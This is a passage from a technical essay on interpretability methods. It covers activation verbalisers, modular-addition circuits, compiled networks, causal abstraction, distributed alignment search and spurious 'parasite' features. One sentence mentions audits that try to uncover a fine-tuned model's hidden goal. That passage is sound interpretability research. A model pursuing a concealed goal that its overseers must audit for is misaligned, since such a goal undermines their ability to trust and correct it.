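A fair task needs an intermediate that the describing model can't get from the prompt or from its own knowledge. Secret words come close. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time in models based on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that uses the model's internals. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that verbalizers trained on the original models stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions in twelve fine-tuned versions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues recovered the word for most of their models by describing the difference between the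 fine-tuned model's states and the original's. But a secret word isn't a step in a calculation, and the model doesn't have to derive it from a question.

Invented facts could provide such a step. For example, Balesni, Korbak and Evans ask a fine-tuned model who created Nadia's favourite programming language. The intermediate step is Scala, which the model learned was her favourite during fine-tuning. A second model, trained to describe the original model's activations, would know who created Scala but not which language Nadia prefers. If its description mentioned Scala, that information would have to come from the fine-tuned model's activations.

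The reader must not learn the invented fact itself. One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audits had this weakness because they built the autoencoder from the same model whose hidden goal they were trying to uncover. They acknowledge that the verbalizer started with implicit knowledge of the documents behind that goal. The state must also come from before the answer forms, because a reader that finds the name of Scala's creator can infer Scala from it.

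Arithmetic is harder to protect because the value of 4 + 17 is fixed. A researcher could instead change the value inside the model. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, patching the state so that 21 becomes 30 should change the answer from 49 to 67. That answer would serve as a positive control by showing that the model used the inserted value. A reader that reconstructs the prompt would still report 21 and 42, while one that reads the altered state should report 30 or 60. Bazzani and Mossing run a similar test with concepts, inserting them at layer 12 and looking for them in descriptions of later states.

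The model's mistakes would be a better check if the reader didn't make them too. Researchers could give the reader the original problem as text, let it write as much as it normally would, and keep only the cases where it avoids the model's mistake. Suppose a model is given a = 1 + b and b = 2 + 3 and answers a = 7, while the reader solves the problem correctly from the text. If the reader then describes the model's state as containing b = 6, it is probably not just solving the problem itself.

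The opposite control would use states from before the model has done the calculation. At the end of a sum, an early layer may contain copies of the digits but not their total. If patching shows that the layer doesn't contain the total and the reader's description includes it anyway, the reader has done the addition. Oracles suit this test because they train on states from several depths. A standard autoencoder trains on only one layer and may fail on others simply because their states are unfamiliar.

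## Small networks, and why one task has several valid sets of intermediates

All of these checks assume that the researcher has picked the right intermediate to look for. Researchers usually pick one that a person would write down when solving the task. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the brackets suggest 21, but many tasks contain no such hint. Small networks trained on simple arithmetic show that these tasks can have several valid sets of intermediates.

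### One sum, three groupings

Suppose a network learns to compute x + y + w modulo 7, the remainder after dividing the sum by 7. For x = 3, y = 5 and w = 6, the sum is 14 and the answer is 0. The network could add any two of the numbers first. These three routes have different intermediates but give the same answer on all 343 possible inputs, so accuracy can't distinguish them.

A readout also can't show which intermediates the network used, because a probe could compute all three from the answer and copied inputs, as in the example of Maya's stickers.

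An intervention can be a better test. A second problem, x = 2, y = 1 and w = 4, also has the answer 0. An experimenter can save a state from the network's run on this problem, insert it into the run on the first problem, and let the network finish.

| Grouping | Intermediate in the first problem | Intermediate in the second problem | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x + y) + w | 1 | 3 | 3 + 6 = 9, which is 2 |
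| x + (y + w) | 4 | 5 | 3 + 5 = 8, which is 1 |
| (x + w) + y | 2 | 6 | 6 + 5 = 11, which is 4 |

If the state carries only a copy of x, y or w, the answer becomes 6, 3 or 5. If the answer stays at 0, the state carries either the finished answer or nothing that affects it. So each of the seven possible outputs indicates something different about what the state carries.

A state with separate copies of x and y would also produce 2, because later layers could add the new copies. The researcher can test for this by replacing only the part of the state that encodes x. The answer changes to 6 if the network uses separate copies, and stays at 0 if it relies on a finished sum.

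A network could also reach the answer without using any of the three groupings. It could compute x − w and then add y + 2w, which gives 4 + 17 = 21 and again the answer 0, or it could combine all three numbers at once. A model that reads from left to right can combine only x and y before w appears, but after that it can use any of these methods.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known study of how a small network solves such a task is Nanda, Chan and colleagues' *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs, and after around 10,000 passes through the data it could also add the rest.

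To add 100 and 50 modulo 113, a person gets 150 and subtracts 113, leaving 37. The obvious known intermediate is 150. Nanda and colleagues found that the network instead treats numbers as angles. It uses five "key frequencies", 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency k, the number a becomes an angle of k·a/113 of a full turn. The network then works as follows:

1. It represents each input by the sine and cosine of its angle. At frequency 14, ignoring whole turns, 100 is at 0.389 of a turn and 50 is at 0.195.
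2. It combines them into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, here 0.584, using identities such as cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v.
3. It scores each candidate answer c by how closely its angle matches. The candidate 37 is also at 0.584, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.
4. It adds up the scores from all five frequencies.

In symbols, with w = 2πk/113, the score is approximately

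score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(w(a + b − c))

where the sum runs over the key frequencies and αₖ is the weight of each.

The network needs several frequencies because a single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. For example, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35, which rules it out.

The number 150 has no place in this method, since 150 and 37 have the same angle at every frequency.

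The evidence for the trigonometric account is unusually thorough. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Replacing those scores with the formula's reduced the error on new pairs. Removing the key frequencies reduced performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can reach the same answers through a different internal quantity. They worked modulo 59 and called the method above the Clock. Their alternative, the Pizza, also places numbers on a circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

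A 12-hour clock shows the difference between the Clock and Pizza methods. To add 1 and 5, the Clock method moves to 6 on the rim. The Pizza method takes the midpoint between 1 and 5, which lies inside the circle towards 3. The midpoint of 7 and 11, which also sum to 6 on a clock, lies towards 9. Both midpoints are on the line from 3 to 9, so that line stands for the answer 6. Opposite numbers cause trouble because pairs with different sums, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, all have their midpoint at the centre.

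This weakness appears in the formula for the scores at one frequency:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. A Pizza network should therefore be less confident on some pairs than on others with the same sum.

Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a transformer with attention fixed to be uniform. When they isolated one of its circles at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the output scores and the Clock formula about 75%. In a standard transformer, the confidence depended much less on the distance between the inputs. They could move networks from one type to the other by gradually turning attention on, and some networks seemed to be mixtures of the two.

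Only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The others also learned the task, by methods the researchers mostly left for later work. So even if the Clock and the Pizza are both real, they aren't the only possible intermediates for adding two numbers.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They took a Clock network and a Pizza network from Zhong and colleagues' published models, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined each group's input. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points for all pairs of numbers filled a disc. Simply adding the two circular codes would produce a disc, whereas the Clock should produce a ring. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible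 in theory but does not arise naturally.

The teams may disagree partly because they looked at different parts of the network. The disc describes the neurons' inputs, while Nanda and colleagues found the cosine of the summed angle in the neurons' outputs. A network could pass a midpoint into its neurons and read a summed angle from their output.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds of network as using an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In this description, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and together the groups leave only one. This fits the cosines in the example above, where frequency 14 gives almost the same score to 29, 37 and 45, which are eight apart. An angle, a midpoint and a set of candidates can all be reasonable descriptions of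 what a network computes on the way to 37, but none of them is the intermediate value a person would use, 150.

### Networks built around a known program

Researchers may thus reverse-engineer a trained network and still disagree about which intermediates it uses. The alternative is to build a network whose algorithm is known from the start.

Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the hidden state. If a program sums x, y and w by adding x and y first, the researcher knows which layer and directions hold x + y, and that the network never computes y + w.

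A compiled network is a good positive control because a tool that fails on it has a clear problem. But the test is easy, since most of the network's weights are zero, its variables don't overlap, and it performs only one task. Ordinary training tends to pack many quantities into the same directions and to leave several routes to the same answer, so a tool that works on a compiled network may still fail on a language model.

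In 2024, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues introduced InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose weights look more like those of ordinary networks. They start from a known program, assign its variables to parts of a network, and train the network to respect that assignment. Swapping the part assigned to x + y between two problems must change the answer as it would in the program, while swapping a part with no assigned role must leave the answer unchanged.

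The researchers trained these networks to pass swap tests, so methods based on swaps have an advantage on them. Ordinary training rewards only a language model's output, so it doesn't push the model to keep x + y in a single place where it can be replaced.

### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

A researcher can propose an algorithm even for a network that nobody designed, then test whether the network behaves like that algorithm under interventions. The theory behind this method is causal abstraction, and its standard formal treatment is Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* (2025).

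This approach treats both the algorithm and the network as systems of variables that a researcher can overwrite. For example, the algorithm might have one intermediate, s = x + y, and an answer, s + w. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if some part of the network corresponds to s and overwriting that part always has the same effect as overwriting s. A network can give the right answers without any intervention and still fail this test.

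The part that plays the role of s is unlikely to be a single neuron. It may be a combination of directions in the hidden state. Distributed alignment search looks for those directions by training:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, a token position and a number of directions, n.
2. Take a base problem, such as 3, 5, 6, and a source problem, such as 2, 1, 4, and save the hidden state of each.
3. Rotate both states with a matrix R, which starts out arbitrary. This describes the same states along a new set of axes.
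4. Replace the first n coordinates of the base state with those of the source state, and rotate back.
5. Let the network finish, and compare its answer with the one the algorithm predicts, which is 2 for the grouping (x + y) + w.
6. Adjust R to reduce the error, leaving the network's own weights alone, and repeat over many pairs of problems.
7. Test the final R on new pairs. The share of answers that match the prediction is the interchange intervention accuracy.

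Steps 3 and 4 amount to

h(new) = h(base) + Rᵀ D R (h(source) − h(base))

where D keeps the first n coordinates and sets the rest to zero.

To compare the three groupings, a researcher would run the search three times, with 2, 1 and 4 as the target answers in the example. A high score for one and low scores for the others would be good evidence for that grouping at that position. The search can still succeed by finding separate copies of x and y and swapping both, so it needs the extra check described earlier. (This is the method that located the unwritten value in the five small control networks for two-step arithmetic.)

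### How MIB scores methods

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) compares methods on ordinary language models in two tracks. In the first, a method has to find a circuit, the components and connections that matter for a task, and its score reflects how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. In the second, a method receives an algorithm and has to locate one of its variables in the model, and its score is the interchange intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search did best on the second track.

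One of the variables is the carry in two-digit addition, which *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with two problems. The base problem, 27 + 64 = 91, has a carry, and the source problem, 18 + 11 = 29, does not. If a method has found the carry, inserting the source's carry into the base problem should change the answer from 91 to 81.

Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of such sums right, but distributed alignment search with rotations could not find a carry in it. The benchmark scores this as a failure of the method, but it could equally mean that the model has no separate carry, as the traced sum of 36 and 59 suggested for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers can't tell which explanation is correct for an ordinary model, as they could for a compiled network.

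### Several algorithms that fit one network

A high score is also less conclusive than it seems, because it doesn't rule out other algorithms. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation of simple logical functions. They found four kinds of non-uniqueness:

- Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly.
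- A single circuit had several valid interpretations.
- Several algorithms matched the same network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.
- For one algorithm, several different parts of the network matched equally well.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of a task with several valid sets of intermediates. The task is to decide whether two pairs of items either both match or both differ. For two diamonds and two smiling faces, the answer is yes. The natural algorithm computes whether the first pair match (B₁) and whether the second pair match (B₂), then checks whether B₁ equals B₂.

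Another algorithm computes B₁ and computes the final answer directly from all four items. It has no variable for B₂, but B₂ can always be recovered because it is true exactly when B₁ equals the answer. Each set of variables can therefore be translated into the other, and a researcher who allows such translations can say that the second algorithm implements the first. The sticker problem has the same logical form.

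*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the map between a network and an algorithm need not be unique. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), an abstraction still holds under any one-to-one change of the variables used to describe the network. Agreement under interventions therefore doesn't determine where in the network a variable is.

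Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks, and larger ones may allow fewer explanations that fit, or more. Having several is not always a problem, since any of them may do if the aim is to control a network. But it matters a great deal when claiming that a model computed x + y as an intermediate step.

### When any network matches any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, which can pick out only straight directions. Some networks seem to store information along curves, which is a reason to allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, the test becomes empty. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

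1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Every layer preserves all the information about the input, so that different inputs always have different hidden states.
3. Every layer has, for each possible output, some hidden state that produces it.
4. The network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to make room for the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

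The second and third assumptions matter most. If a state identifies its input exactly, a sufficiently complicated map can look up what the algorithm would answer after a swap, and if some state produces that answer, the map can supply that state. In the example with three numbers, all three groupings would score 100% on a network that uses only one of them. The second assumption holds almost surely for untrained transformers with exact arithmetic. The third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

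The theorem proves only that such a map exists, not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps on real networks. On the task with two pairs, they tested three algorithms on a small trained network. With rotations, the scores for two of the algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which a researcher might take as a sign of where the network uses the variables. That sign disappeared with flexible maps, which gave nearly perfect scores in every layer. The third algorithm, which copies the first item before answering, stayed near 50% with every map, apparently because even the flexible maps were not powerful enough.

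The results on untrained networks are more damaging. On the same task, a network with random weights reached over 80%. The researchers also used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Language models with random weights matched a proposed algorithm for this task perfectly, though they can't do the task at all. So in practice, a match doesn't require the fifth assumption to hold.

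### Replies to the triviality result

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They grant that a network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, because each map does give a way of controlling its output. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network. A good explanation should predict what a system will do in new situations, and a map tailored to known inputs is unlikely to. They cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help predict how models behave on variants of a task.

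In support of this, Sutter and colleagues found that the flexible map scored low when the names in the test sentences did not appear in training. Testing on new inputs is a useful check, but the inputs have to differ enough from those used in training. Their maps for untrained networks succeeded on new examples of the familiar kind, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have exposed them. For a network that adds three numbers, holding out certain numbers altogether or writing the problems in a new format would be a better test than holding out random problems.

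The other obvious response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. In one language model, the linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training. That makes linear maps look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy.

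### Dormant directions and the reply

Linear maps can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in which a swap works by combining two directions that are unrelated in normal operation. One differs between inputs but has no effect on later layers. The other is dormant, meaning it is the same for all inputs but would change the output if it were changed.

Suppose a state has just these two numbers, with a base state of (−1, 0) and a source state of (1, 0). Swapping the first number doesn't change the output because later layers ignore it, and neither does swapping the second, because it is 0 in both states. Swapping only the part that lies along the diagonal between them does change the output. The states differ by (2, 0), and the diagonal part of that difference is (1, 1), so the new state is (0, 1). The second, dormant number is now 1 instead of 0, which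 changes the output even though swapping the whole state would not.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such a swap is not necessarily an illusion. A network may store a real variable along a direction that lies partly in a region later layers ignore. Intervening on that variable will then also affect the ignored region, which alone doesn't make the intervention unfaithful. This limited claim seems right. An analyst can often split a perfectly good direction into an ignored part and a dormant part, so finding that split doesn't prove that a result is either spurious or sound.

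### A spurious carry in two-digit addition

In *Parasite Features*, published in November 2026, Sutter and colleagues extend the objection to cases where neither direction is ignored or dormant. The objection applies when one direction separates the inputs, another steers the output, and the model doesn't normally connect them. They prove that an invertible linear map can always join the two directions if the inputs are separated clearly enough. They also prove a version for rotations, under stricter conditions.

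Their clearest demonstration uses an algorithm that no competent model of English should have. The algorithm makes the verb singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They used rotations plus a small linear adjustment in two dimensions, which is only slightly more than the standard method allows. Swapping the resulting "feature" in the small language model Pythia-1b made the verb follow the subject's gender.

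They then applied the same method to the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeded where rotations had failed, which would normally count as finding the missing intermediate. Several checks suggest otherwise:

- The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by 10. For a genuine feature, the agreement between a singular or plural subject and its verb, the two could be lined up.
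- Removing both directions reduced the model's accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%, though removing random directions left it at about 99.1%.
- The same information about carrying could be connected to changes in the answer by amounts other than 10, which no carry would produce.

The last check is the most useful because any researcher could add it as a control. If a method can make the carry change an answer by an arbitrary amount, its success in changing the answer by 10 is weak evidence that the model uses a carry. The small drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, since other circuits may compensate.

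None of this proves that Llama doesn't represent a carry. Sutter and colleagues point out that it could do so in a form that linear maps can't isolate.
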